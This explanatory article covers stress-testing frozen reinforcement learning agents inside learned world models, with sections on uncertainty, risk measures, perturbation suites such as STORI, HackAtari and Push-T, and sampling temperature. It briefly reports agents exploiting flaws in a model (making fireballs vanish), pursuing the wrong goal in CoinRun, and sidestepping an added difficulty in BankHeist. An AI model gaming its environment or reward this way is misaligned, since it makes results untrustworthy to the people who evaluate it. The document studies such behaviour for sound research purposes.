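# Testing the robustness of reinforcement learning agents in stochastic learned world models

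## Agents, learned world models and what a stress test measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The environment may be a video game, a physics simulator with a robot arm, or a real street. A stress test comes after training. The tester stops the agent from learning further, makes the environment harder than usual, and looks for the point at which the agent fails.

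Engineers have traditionally made harder environments by programming them by hand. A newer method is to train a neural network, called a world model, on recordings until it predicts what happens next, and then run the agent inside those predictions. Because the world model predicts a range of possible outcomes, a tester can push it towards noisier or more adverse ones without programming any physics. But the world model is learned, just as the agent is, so when the agent fails, the cause may be a flaw in either one.

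### The agent and its environment

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process. At every step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward rule assigns a numerical reward. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, the earlier history adds no information about what comes next.

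Agents rarely observe the full state. For example, a single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A *partially observable* Markov decision process models this situation, in which the agent has to rely on its past observations and actions.

The policy is the rule that maps that history to the next action. It stays fixed throughout a test. The return is the total reward the policy collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

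$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, set γ to 0.997, at which a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Testers often drop the discount and report the plain score. In Pong each point is worth +1 or −1 and the first side to 21 wins, so the return of one game lies between −21 and 21.

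The return varies from game to game even for a frozen policy, because the environment is random and sometimes the policy is too. A stress test measures how the whole distribution of returns changes as conditions get worse.

### The world model, and a rollout inside it

Written out, a world model is a learned estimate of

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

the distribution of the next observation given all observations and actions so far. The thing it predicts may be an image, or a compressed internal code from which a second network can draw the image. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, add a condition that matters for testing: the predicted future has to change with the action in a way that is useful for control. A network that continues a video plausibly whatever the robot does fails this condition.

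A rollout is one episode of the agent acting. Inside a world model it goes like this:

1. The tester takes a real starting observation, preferably from an episode outside the model's training data.
2. The policy maps it to an action.
3. The model turns the history and the action into a distribution over next observations, and a random draw picks one.
4. The drawn observation joins the history, and the policy receives it exactly as if a camera had recorded it.
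5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends or hits a step limit, and somebody or something scores the result.

If a world model generates only images, something else has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Some models include an extra network that predicts reward and the end of the episode. In the robot experiment in *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), a person checks whether the drawer in the last generated frame is open or closed, as the instruction required.

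This rollout is *closed-loop* because in step 4 the agent acts on the frames the model has just generated. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement, in which the model generates the video from the first observation and a finished list of the policy's actions. That can be a reasonable way to estimate how a given set of attempts would turn out, but it is of little use for a stress test. If the tester makes the generated scene harder halfway through, the actions stay the same, so the test can't show whether the policy would recover.

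In a closed loop, the model's errors feed back into later steps. The drawer experiment allows up to 113 transitions per rollout. If each transition had an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake (a crude assumption, but it gives the scale), only about 32% of full-length rollouts would finish without one. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed such mistakes when they ran one policy, trained in the real game, inside five learned models of Pong. Balls and a paddle disappeared, and a ball reversed direction in mid-flight for no reason. After each such event, the policy goes on choosing actions for a game that no longer follows the rules of Pong.

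### Where the randomness enters

Three families of world model are common in this field. For a tester, the main difference between them is where randomness enters, because the tester can increase or steer it there.

The oldest of the three is the recurrent network with a mixture-density output, which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built for two video games. One network compresses each frame into a latent vector, a short list of numbers (32 for a car-racing game, 64 for a shooting game). A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, then outputs the parameters of several Gaussian bell curves and a weight for each. To get the next latent vector, the program picks a curve according to the weights and draws a point from it. All the randomness comes from this sampling. Using several curves lets the model represent events that either happen or don't, such as a monster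 firing or holding still. A single curve would put much of its weight on something in between.

Models with discrete latent states replace the bell curves with categories. The best-known are the Dreamer models, which made this switch in their second version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). The state consists of a deterministic memory and a list of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed set. The network outputs a probability for every value of every variable, and the program samples each variable separately. In the third version, Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into these probabilities, so that no value is ever certain or impossible. With 32 values per variable, for example, the least likely value keeps a probability of about 0.03%. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) points out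 that models of this type predict a product of separate distributions instead of the joint distribution of the future latent state. If one variable encoded the front half of a car and another the back half, sampling them independently could produce a car that faces both ways. This problem probably gets worse when a tester deliberately flattens the probabilities.

Diffusion models generate the next frame by starting from an image of pure random noise and removing the noise in steps, using a network that has access to the recent frames and actions. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, built one called DIAMOND for Atari games. The Atari version uses three steps and adds no further noise between them, so the same history, action and starting noise always give the same next frame. Other samplers add fresh noise between steps, which introduces more randomness.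 In the game Boxing, where the agent's opponent moves unpredictably, the model produced a blurred average of the opponent's possible positions when it used a single step. With three steps, it showed him in one of them. Most of the large video models that engineers now use to evaluate robots are related to diffusion models. Some recent designs, such as the one Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose in *JEDI*, run the same process on compressed codes instead of pixels to save computing time.

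### Two reasons why a prediction is spread out

After a million rolls of a fair die, the best forecast for the next roll is still one in six for each face, and another million rolls won't improve it. This is *outcome randomness* (aleatoric uncertainty in the technical literature), the spread in outcomes that remains even with a perfect model.

If an unfamiliar die comes up six on its first two rolls, it may be loaded, or this may be luck. A forecaster who initially treats every possible bias as equally likely should now put the chance of another six at 3/8. Most of the doubt is about the die itself, and more rolls would remove it. After 6,000 rolls with 1,000 sixes, the same calculation gives 1/6. The part of the uncertainty that comes from too little data is called *model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty.

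The same forecast can result from either kind of uncertainty. With no rolls at all, the second forecaster also gives every face a probability of one in six, just like the forecaster who has seen a million rolls. A world model outputs one distribution per step, and we can't tell from that distribution alone how much of the spread comes from randomness in the environment and how much from limited data.

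Boxing is a case of the first kind, with a twist. The 26 standard Atari test games, Boxing among them, are deterministic according to Lim and colleagues, so somebody who could read the console's memory could in principle predict the opponent. From the frames alone nobody can. Outcome randomness is therefore relative to what the model gets to observe. Lim and colleagues also added some on purpose, by varying at random, between two and six, the number of frames the game skips after each action. No quantity of training data would reveal the next skip. (Their model beat the third Dreamer on all three games they altered this way, which is suggestive but only three games.)

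Alonso and colleagues trained a larger DIAMOND model on 87 hours of people playing the shooting game Counter-Strike, and found that players inside the model could jump again in mid-air. In the real game a second jump does nothing, but the recordings contained too few attempts for the network to learn this. The model drew the false jump clearly, with no sign of uncertainty, so a tester can't rely on thin data to show up as visible spread in the model's predictions.

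A video model can generate realistic outcomes but get their probabilities wrong. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, describe a pedestrian at the kerb who may wait, cross behind the car, or step out in front of it. A model can generate the third case without assigning it a reliable probability. If an agent crashes in 4% of generated rollouts, we need further evidence before treating 4% as its crash rate on the road.

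Both examples involve *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a learned system was trained on and those it now meets. A stress test deliberately creates this shift for the agent. In a hand-written simulator, the shift affects only the agent. A friction coefficient, for example, is a number in a formula that works as well at 0.2 as at 0.8. In a learned world model, the harder conditions may also lie outside the model's training data, so the model's predictions can get worse at the same time as the agent's performance.

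### Robustness as a curve

People often say that an agent is or isn't robust, as if it were one property. It is more useful to think of a curve. Let δ be the severity of some change, with δ = 0 for normal conditions, and let

$$J(\pi, \delta)$$

be the average return of the frozen policy π at severity δ. Robustness to that change is the shape of J as δ grows. One policy may lose a little with every increment; another may hold perfectly level and then drop off a cliff. An agent can also have a fine curve for sensor noise and a terrible one for moved objects.

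A displacement of ten centimetres means the same thing in any study. Many of a learned model's adjustable settings, such as the temperature that flattens or sharpens its sampling distribution, have no fixed counterpart in the world, so a curve with one of them on its horizontal axis is hard to compare with anything outside the model.

At any single severity there are many rollouts, and someone has to boil their returns down. Take ten games of Pong by a hypothetical agent A:

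20, 19, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12, −4, −12

The *mean* of 12 suggests a comfortable win, but the *worst case* of −12 is a clear defeat. The third summary, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), comes from finance and lies between the two. It is the average over a stated worst fraction of cases. For the worst 20% of ten games, CVaR is the average of the two lowest scores, (−12 − 4) / 2 = −8. When the fraction doesn't give a whole number of games, the last game counts in part. The worst 25% is two and a half games, so the third-lowest score gets half weight and CVaR is (−12 − 4 + ½ · 12) / 2.5 = −4. CVaR here equals the worst case at a fraction of 10% and the mean at 100%.

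Compare a duller agent B, whose ten games end 14, 14, 13, 13, 12, 12, 11, 11, 10, 10.

| | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | −8 | −12 |
| Agent B | 12 | 10 | 10 |

These two have the same mean. Relying on the mean may be fine for a game, but not for a robot next to a person. The worst case depends on a single rollout and can only stay the same or get worse as the tester runs more, so two laboratories that run different numbers of rollouts can report different worst cases for the same agent. CVaR is steadier, but with ten games the 20% figure still depends on only two results, and a serious estimate needs hundreds of rollouts. CVaR also inherits any error in the model's probabilities, because they determine which outcomes make up the worst 20%.

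The tester can also compute all three summaries across severities instead of across rollouts. The tester then has to use judgment to choose which severities to include and, for the mean and CVaR, how much weight to give each one.

### When a failure counts as brittleness

An agent is *brittle* if its performance falls sharply under a change that leaves the task solvable. The tester decides how large a drop counts as sharp, ideally before looking at the results. Hafner and colleagues instead use the word for training algorithms that need retuning on every new problem.

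The second half of the definition matters most, because brittleness depends on the gap between the agent's curve and the curve of the best policy available under the same conditions. If somebody modifies Pong so that the right-hand paddle no longer moves, every policy loses nearly every point, so a drop from 18 to around −21 shows nothing about the agent. If the paddle instead moves 20% more slowly and the agent drops from 18 to −5 while some other policy still scores 16, the agent is brittle.

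In practice nobody has the best possible policy, so testers use a stand-in, such as another agent, a human player or a planner with extra information. The task is solvable if the stand-in succeeds, but it may still be solvable if the stand-in fails.

Learned models make this harder because their flaws can make an agent fail or let a stand-in succeed. The failures that Lu and colleagues catalogued include a ball that vanished and a game that stopped responding properly to the player's actions. An agent that misses a ball because the model made it vanish isn't brittle. A stand-in can also succeed by exploiting a flaw in the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did when it found ways of moving that made enemy fireballs go out. That kind of success wouldn't prove that the real task can be done.

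### Training in a model, testing in a model, testing an agent with a model inside

World models have several uses, and three of them are easy to mix up because each involves an agent and a world model.

In *training inside a world model*, the policy learns from practice in the model. Dreamer works this way, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classifies it as background planning. *Testing inside a world model*, the subject here, keeps the policy frozen and uses the model to supply the conditions for judging it. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that such a model must match real trials in how different policies rank, whether they succeed or fail, and what risks they carry, and that good-looking video is not enough.

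In *testing an agent that contains a world model*, the model is part of the agent. The robot system in *WorldPlanner* (2025), for instance, uses a diffusion model to search through possible futures before it moves. A stress test of that robot in a real kitchen tests the planner and its model together, and the kitchen is still the environment. Some agents fall in between. DreamerV3 does not plan when it acts, but its policy takes the world model's internal state as input, so the agent still needs part of the model to act.

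A world model that produced a strong agent can still be a poor test environment. Lu and colleagues reproduced five well-known agents, froze each one's final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. In real Pong, the original DIAMOND agent scored 19.7 and the new policy scored −9.6. For STORM, the scores were 18.7 and −21.0, the lowest possible. For each of the four models they could run on all 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22.

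These numbers probably overstate the problem for testers, because training pushes a policy toward whatever earns reward in the model, including by exploiting its errors, and a frozen policy is no longer being trained. Lu and colleagues also had only one training run per original agent. More relevant to testing, they found that the video looked consistent when each agent's original policy ran in its own world model. The ball started to vanish only when they brought in a policy from outside. The model's faults are therefore hardest to notice when a tester runs an agent in the same model that trained it.

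## Robustness tests that change the environment explicitly

The older way to stress-test an agent is to change something directly in its ordinary simulator, game or robot set-up, such as the friction of the floor or the colour of a block. Such a change is an *explicit perturbation*. This method needs no learned model, and the rest of the environment still runs on its original rules, so a failure can't be the result of a learned model's errors. There is little reason to accept those errors by testing in a world model unless it offers something that explicit perturbations lack.

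### What a tester can change

A tester can interfere at any point in the loop between the agent and its environment.

It is easiest to start by changing the *observation*. A small program called a wrapper sits between the environment and the agent and alters what the agent receives without changing the underlying game. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) give an example for Pong in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing world models. The wrapper adds random noise to the pixel values, which normally run from 0 to 255. The tester sets the standard deviation of the noise, which is 8 in this example.

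*Actions* can also go wrong on their way to the environment. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, replace the agent's chosen action with a random one 30% of the time. If P(s′ | s, a) is the original transition rule and C(ã | a) is the probability that the environment executes ã when the agent chose a, the agent now faces

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde a} C(\tilde a \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde a).$$

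The tester sets C and leaves P unchanged. The nominal 30% slightly overstates the disturbance because a random draw sometimes matches the action the agent had already chosen. With uniform draws, the action changes on about 22.5% of steps in Breakout, which has four actions, and about 28% in Boxing, which has 18.

Changing the *dynamics* alters P itself. In the physics environments on Maes and colleagues' platform, floor friction is a named parameter that the tester can fix or draw from a range. A test can also change the *starting state*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) starts each Atari game with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, so the moment when the agent takes over varies.

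Changing a scene's *appearance*, unlike adding observation noise, leaves all the information the agent needs in the picture. Maes and colleagues can make the background any colour by setting its red, green and blue values.

The last option is to change *other agents*. In Atari Pong, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down. Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which shows when the ball is flying towards the agent. During that time, they keep overwriting the opponent's position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball.

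The tester also decides when a change applies. Maes and colleagues' platform sets a factor such as friction at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the end, whereas STORI draws its random actions separately at each step. An agent with memory could work out within an episode that friction is low, but it can't learn to predict STORI's random draws.

### Sticky actions, new levels and hostile opponents

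The Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent can in principle score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues recommended *sticky actions* in 2018, where the emulator has a 0.25 probability of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. Most of the field adopted this setting for both training and testing, so it is now a weak stress test, because agents have already trained under the same conditions.

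Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2020, tests whether agents have memorised their training levels. It consists of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones. This reveals memorisation, but it may not reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When Di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, agents often ran past it to the end.

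A learned opponent can find weaknesses that a list of changes would miss. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The new program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. Human amateurs could beat the new program, so KataGo's losses to it count as brittleness in the sense used here.

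### Suites for robot control and noisy Atari games

Researchers have since packaged such changes into standard suites. Robust Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, covers sixty robotics and control tasks. According to Barsainyan and colleagues, it groups its changes by whether they disrupt observations, actions or the environment. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which Zouitine and colleagues released in 2024, adds environmental shifts to six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

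STORI brings the approach to Atari and includes conditions that change in the middle of an episode. Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of randomness:

- *Action noise*: the environment sometimes executes a different action from the one the agent chose.
- *Random events*: something unpredictable happens whatever the agent does.
- *Drift*: the rules change over time, either once or in a cycle.
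- *Learning from images*: the picture contains the relevant information, but the agent has to learn how to extract it. Ordinary Atari belongs here and serves as the baseline.
- *Missing information*: part of the state isn't in the picture at all.

Two world-model agents, DreamerV3 and the transformer-based STORM, were trained in variants of four games. The table gives mean scores over three training runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

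| Game and condition | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakout**, ordinary game | 60.7 ± 41.9 | 24.2 ± 3.6 |
| Action noise: 30% random actions | 8.7 ± 0.3 | 9.2 ± 1.7 |
| Random events: 25% of block hits don't count | 13.8 ± 3.3 | 16.4 ± 2.0 |
| Drift: ball mostly hidden after 300 steps | 14.9 ± 1.7 | 20.5 ± 2.9 |
| Missing: ball visible only in one window | 10.7 ± 0.4 | 12.1 ± 0.9 |
| Missing: left half hidden 75% of the time | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 6.5 ± 2.5 |
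| Missing: only a random circle visible | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 4.0 ± 1.4 |
| **Boxing**, ordinary game | 84.2 ± 1.7 | 86.2 ± 11.3 |
| Action noise: 30% random actions | 39.3 ± 6.8 | 29.5 ± 15.4 |
| Random events: boxers swap colours 6–7 times a round | 43.0 ± 32.0 | 54.7 ± 20.4 |
| Drift: opponent often hidden after 300 steps | 42.2 ± 35.5 | 22.4 ± 3.5 |
| Missing: score and clock hidden | 86.9 ± 1.3 | 85.2 ± 11.8 |
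| Missing: right half hidden 75% of the time | 61.7 ± 17.7 | 45.4 ± 26.6 |
| Missing: opponent hidden 70% of the time | 56.5 ± 18.5 | 52.7 ± 25.7 |
| **Gopher**, ordinary game | 3,235 ± 444 | 3,812 ± 2,432 |
| Action noise: 30% random actions | 1,137 ± 57 | 1,304 ± 725 |
| Random events: 30% of attempts to fill a hole fail | 11,334 ± 14,761 | 951 ± 188 |
| Drift: tunnels hidden in alternate 600-step blocks | 2,191 ± 407 | 2,315 ± 893 |
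| Missing: tunnels and underground gopher hidden | 1,521 ± 451 | 936 ± 107 |
| **BankHeist**, ordinary game | 562 ± 321 | 1,016 ± 148 |
| Action noise: 30% random actions | 198 ± 21 | 128 ± 31 |
| Random events: sudden move to another city | 664 ± 588 | 468 ± 508 |
| Drift: city blocks often hidden in alternate 600-step blocks | 683 ± 477 | 268 ± 296 |
| Missing: city blocks hidden in 75% of frames | 850 ± 514 | 43 ± 23 |

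Action noise was the only kind of noise that lowered both agents' scores in all four games, by 53% to 87%. Many of the other results are hard to interpret because there are only three runs per cell. For instance, DreamerV3's ordinary Breakout score has a spread of 42 around a mean of 61.

Barsainyan and colleagues trained a new agent in every variant, for 100,000 steps or about two hours of play, instead of testing a frozen agent, so the scores measure how well a training method performs under randomness. They are also a useful reference for tests of frozen agents. For example, if a frozen agent's score in Boxing falls from 84 to 40 when 30% of its actions are random, most of the drop may reflect a harder game, because DreamerV3 reached only 39 after training under the same conditions. Longer training might raise that reference score.

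Hand-made changes can also contain loopholes, which explain two of the high scores. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's score of 11,334 in Gopher to a side effect of how their change cancels rewards. In BankHeist, DreamerV3 largely avoided the added difficulty by learning to stay near the city gates, hop between cities and rob the banks close by. A tester who looked only at the scores would have called both agents robust.

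Barsainyan and colleagues also tested whether the world models had learned the added randomness. They repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in BankHeist, with and without the sudden moves between cities. The moves raised the variance of the real states by roughly 300, but raised the variance that the models predicted by only 0.005 for DreamerV3 and 0.012 for STORM. The paper's conclusion describes this as underestimation "by 300×", but 300 is a difference, not a ratio. The exact figure also depends on very few events, because at a probability of 0.001 per step, 1,000 steps contain about one such move on average. Still, the predicted variance barely changed for either model, so a tester who samples from such a model would probably see too few of the random events it was trained on.

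### Push-T with one thing changed at a time

Maes and colleagues tested three trained systems, LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM, with their weights fixed. Their main example is Push-T, a two-dimensional task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. Each system contains a world model that predicts the consequences of actions in compressed form, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal. The environment is a hand-written simulator, so the world model is part of the agent rather than the environment.

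The experimenters start each task at a moment in a recorded trajectory and use the situation 25 steps later as the goal, so the goal is known to be reachable. The agent has 50 steps to reach it.

When the starts and goals came from expert trajectories, LeWM succeeded in 94% of cases, PLDM in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%. When they came from random movements, the rates fell to 50.8%, 50.8% and 20.0%, even with colours and shapes unchanged. These lower rates are therefore the correct baseline for the factor tests. Comparing LeWM's 6% under a new background colour with its 94% on expert data would greatly overstate the effect of the colour.

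| Factor changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of target marker | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Colour of agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of target marker | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Size of agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Angle of target marker | 20% | 24% | 12% |
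| Angle of agent | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Position of target marker | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Velocity of agent | 16% | 16% | 14% |

Almost every change reduced the success of LeWM and PLDM by more than a third, and often by far more. The exception was PLDM with a differently shaped agent, where success did not change. A new background colour reduced success the most for both systems, even though it leaves the physics of the task unchanged. I would expect changes of size or speed to alter the physics.

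The figures for DINO-WM show much less. Its baseline success rate is so low that it has little room to fall. All the rates under a change are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per cell. With that many episodes and a true success rate of 20%, chance alone would move the result by about six percentage points either way, and most of DINO-WM's results lie within or close to that margin.

Maes and colleagues also examined how background colour affects LeWM. Success stayed high near the original white and on greenish backgrounds, but collapsed as the colour moved towards strong red, blue or purple. The ordinary scene contains a green target marker, so they suspect that the model relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background. The size of the model's prediction error hardly distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. The planner may also contribute to the failures,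 because it carries out all 25 steps of a plan before observing the scene again and so can correct its course only once within the 50 steps.

### Games made easier

If an agent fails in a harder game, the game may be too hard. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by making games easier. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a motorway, all the cars stand still. In one version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and the coconuts they throw are gone.

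They tested six kinds of image-based agent, most of them with published weights and all trained only on the original games. To compare games with different scoring, they calculated a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{mod} - R_{mod}) - (M_{orig} - R_{orig})}{|M_{orig} - R_{orig}|}$$

M is the agent's score and R is the score of an agent that acts at random, each measured in either the original or the modified game. If a Pong agent scores 18 in the original game and −5 in the modified one, and a random agent scores −21 in both, the change is (16 − 39) / 39, or −59%. At −100%, the agent does no better than random play.

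For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number). Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. Human scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in BankHeist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation is a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. The other algorithms did worse overall.

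Giving the agents a list of objects and positions instead of pixels helped only partly. SCoBots, an object-based design that chooses actions with decision trees, kept its performance losses below 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes barely affected the object-based agents, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance.

The study's design exaggerates the contrast between people and agents in two ways. The researchers chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them, so "10 out of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games in general. People could also keep learning while they played the variations, but the agents could not. Neither point undermines the finding that the variations are playable and that the agents play many of them badly.

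Individual scores also vary more than the averages. When a variation of Amidar turned the player's figure into a paint roller, the score of DQN, a classic Atari agent, fell from 867 to 71, while the score of i-DQN, a newer relative, fell only from 666 to 529. In the "Obelix" version of Asterix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. A rise of that size probably comes from more generous scoring rather than better play. The formula subtracts the score of random play but doesn't correct for a game in which everything is worth more points.

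*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment. HackAtari overwrites the console's memory, so it can only change what is stored there. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 games from scratch, which lets a tester move the ladders, alter gravity or turn a bonus into a penalty. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm, on 15 of the rewritten games and then changed the rules. Performance again mostly fell and rarely improved.

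### What a specified change can establish

The main strength of an explicit test is that it identifies a cause. For example, Blüml and colleagues report that Pong agents perform worse when the opponent's paddle stops following the ball. The agents had been using that paddle to estimate the ball's height. No number of ordinary games would have revealed this, because the paddle and the ball move together in them. Maps of which parts of the image influence an agent's decision would not have revealed it either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play.

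The severity of a change is also repeatable. If a shield in Space Invaders is moved three pixels to the right, it moves by the same amount in every laboratory that runs the same software. Different kinds of change, such as a displacement and a change of colour, still can't be compared in severity. Blüml and colleagues list the lack of a common difficulty scale among HackAtari's limitations.

Using the same software also matters. Delfosse and colleagues aimed for games that present the same learning task as the originals, checked them against manuals and had people play both versions side by side. But they say that small differences in implementation prevent an agent trained in one simulator from playing directly in the other. If agents can fail in a careful, hand-coded copy, a failure in a learned copy may not be caused by the stress the tester added.

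Explicit tests usually include a check that the task is still solvable, as the examples above show. The tester can remove dangers, have people play the changed task, or take the goal from a recording. The check is weakest when the change makes the task harder and the only reference for comparison is another trained agent.

### Changes that nobody thought of

Each test so far required someone to first suspect a specific dependency. For example, someone had to suspect that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle before testing it with the paddle frozen. An agent may have many such dependencies, and a suite reveals only those that its designers thought to include. Blüml and colleagues also warn that developers may tune their agents to a popular suite's changes, which would make the suite less informative over time.

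Making the change also takes work. Freezing a paddle meant finding the right memory cell, and moving a ladder meant rewriting the game. A kitchen or a street may have no program to edit, so testers would have to rearrange the physical place or first write a detailed simulator.

The tester has to choose a range of values to test, and the failure rate depends heavily on that choice. For example, suppose an agent fails only when friction is below 0.3, and always fails then. If the tester draws friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0, the agent fails 12.5% of tests, but if the range is 0.1 to 0.5, it fails 50%.

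Designers have replies to some of this. One is to let a computer search the range for the worst setting instead of averaging over it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\pi, \delta),$$

where Δ is the set of allowed changes and J is the frozen agent's average return, as before. A common way to search is the cross-entropy method. The program draws a few hundred settings, runs the agent in each, keeps the tenth or so with the lowest returns, draws new settings around those, and repeats. Maes and colleagues' planners use the same procedure to choose actions, with 300 candidates, 30 survivors and 30 rounds. At that size, a search over environments needs at least 9,000 rollouts. A fast simulator can manage this easily, but a robot that needs a minute per attempt would be busy for more than six days.

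The search removes the need to guess which combination is worst, which matters because combinations multiply quickly. The 13 factors in the Push-T table, with ten settings each, give ten trillion combinations. But the search still depends on somebody's choice of factors and limits. It also tends to find settings that no agent could handle, such as a floor too slippery to move on. A better target is the gap between a reference agent and the agent under test,

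$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \big[ J(\pi_{ref}, \delta) - J(\pi, \delta) \big],$$

since the gap is large only where the reference agent shows that a good result is possible.

Another approach is to use knowledge of the task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that a task's definition already indicates where agents will fail, such as when Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling in, has more holes, or when a control problem starts further from its stable state. This saves a lot of searching. But because the approach targets harder versions of a task, it would have missed all the HackAtari failures, which appeared when games got easier.

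The hardest problem is that real conditions occur in combinations. If a tester draws the colours of the block and the background in Push-T independently, they will sometimes match and make the block invisible. On a road, independent draws of weather and grip can produce heavy snow with the grip of dry asphalt, and an agent's failure there would be little evidence of how well it drives. Maes and colleagues' platform lets designers attach a rule to a factor and redraw any value that breaks it. This works for matching colours, but for a rainy street, someone would have to specify how the water changes the grip, the reflections, the visibility and the behaviour of other drivers. Recordings of rainy streets already contain these relationships, and a world model that has learned them can generate the combination without anyone specifying them.

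## Raising the randomness of a learned model

A tester can make a learned world model harsher without retraining it by changing the temperature, a number that controls how the program samples from the model's predictions. At temperatures above 1, unlikely outcomes come up more often than the model predicts, and below 1 they come up less often. The best-known use of temperature is a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents for a scene from the video game Doom. Because the experiment was about training, its results need careful interpretation when applied to testing a finished agent.

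### What temperature does to a prediction

In a mixture-density network, each bell curve k has a centre, a variance σ² and a raw score s, called a logit. To turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, the program exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, added a temperature τ to a network that draws sketches, and Ha and Schmidhuber cite that paper for their own temperature setting. It enters in two places:

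$$\pi_k(\tau) = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \sigma_k^2(\tau) = \tau\,\sigma_k^2.$$

The first formula affects which curve the program picks. The second makes every curve wider or narrower around the same centre.

Dividing the scores by τ raises the odds between any two curves to the power 1/τ. Suppose one curve stands for "a monster throws a fireball", with a weight of 0.10, and the other stands for "the monster holds still", with a weight of 0.90. The odds of a fireball are 1 to 9. At τ = 2 they become the square root of that, 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. At τ = 0.5 they become the square, 1 to 81, or a probability of about 0.012.

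| Temperature | Fireball per step | At least one in 20 steps | Width of each curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 in 10 billion | almost never | × 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 1.2% | 22% | × 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 10% | 88% | × 1 |
| 1.15 | 12.9% | 94% | × 1.07 |
| 1.30 | 15.6% | 97% | × 1.14 |
| 2.00 | 25% | 99.7% | × 1.41 |

Equal weights stay equal at every temperature, so if the monster already has an even chance of firing in the model, a higher temperature won't make it fire more. The rarest outcomes have the largest relative increases in probability. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step rises to about 1 in 100 at τ = 2.

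Even a temperature slightly above 1 can matter, because the program makes many draws at each step. *Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) describes the Doom model as having a separate set of curves for each of the 64 numbers in the latent vector. If each number has one main curve with a weight of 99% and one minor curve with 1%, all 64 draws come from the main curves in 53% of steps at τ = 1, 31% at 1.15, and 0.2% at 2. Some mixtures of draws from main and minor curves may not correspond to any picture the game could produce.

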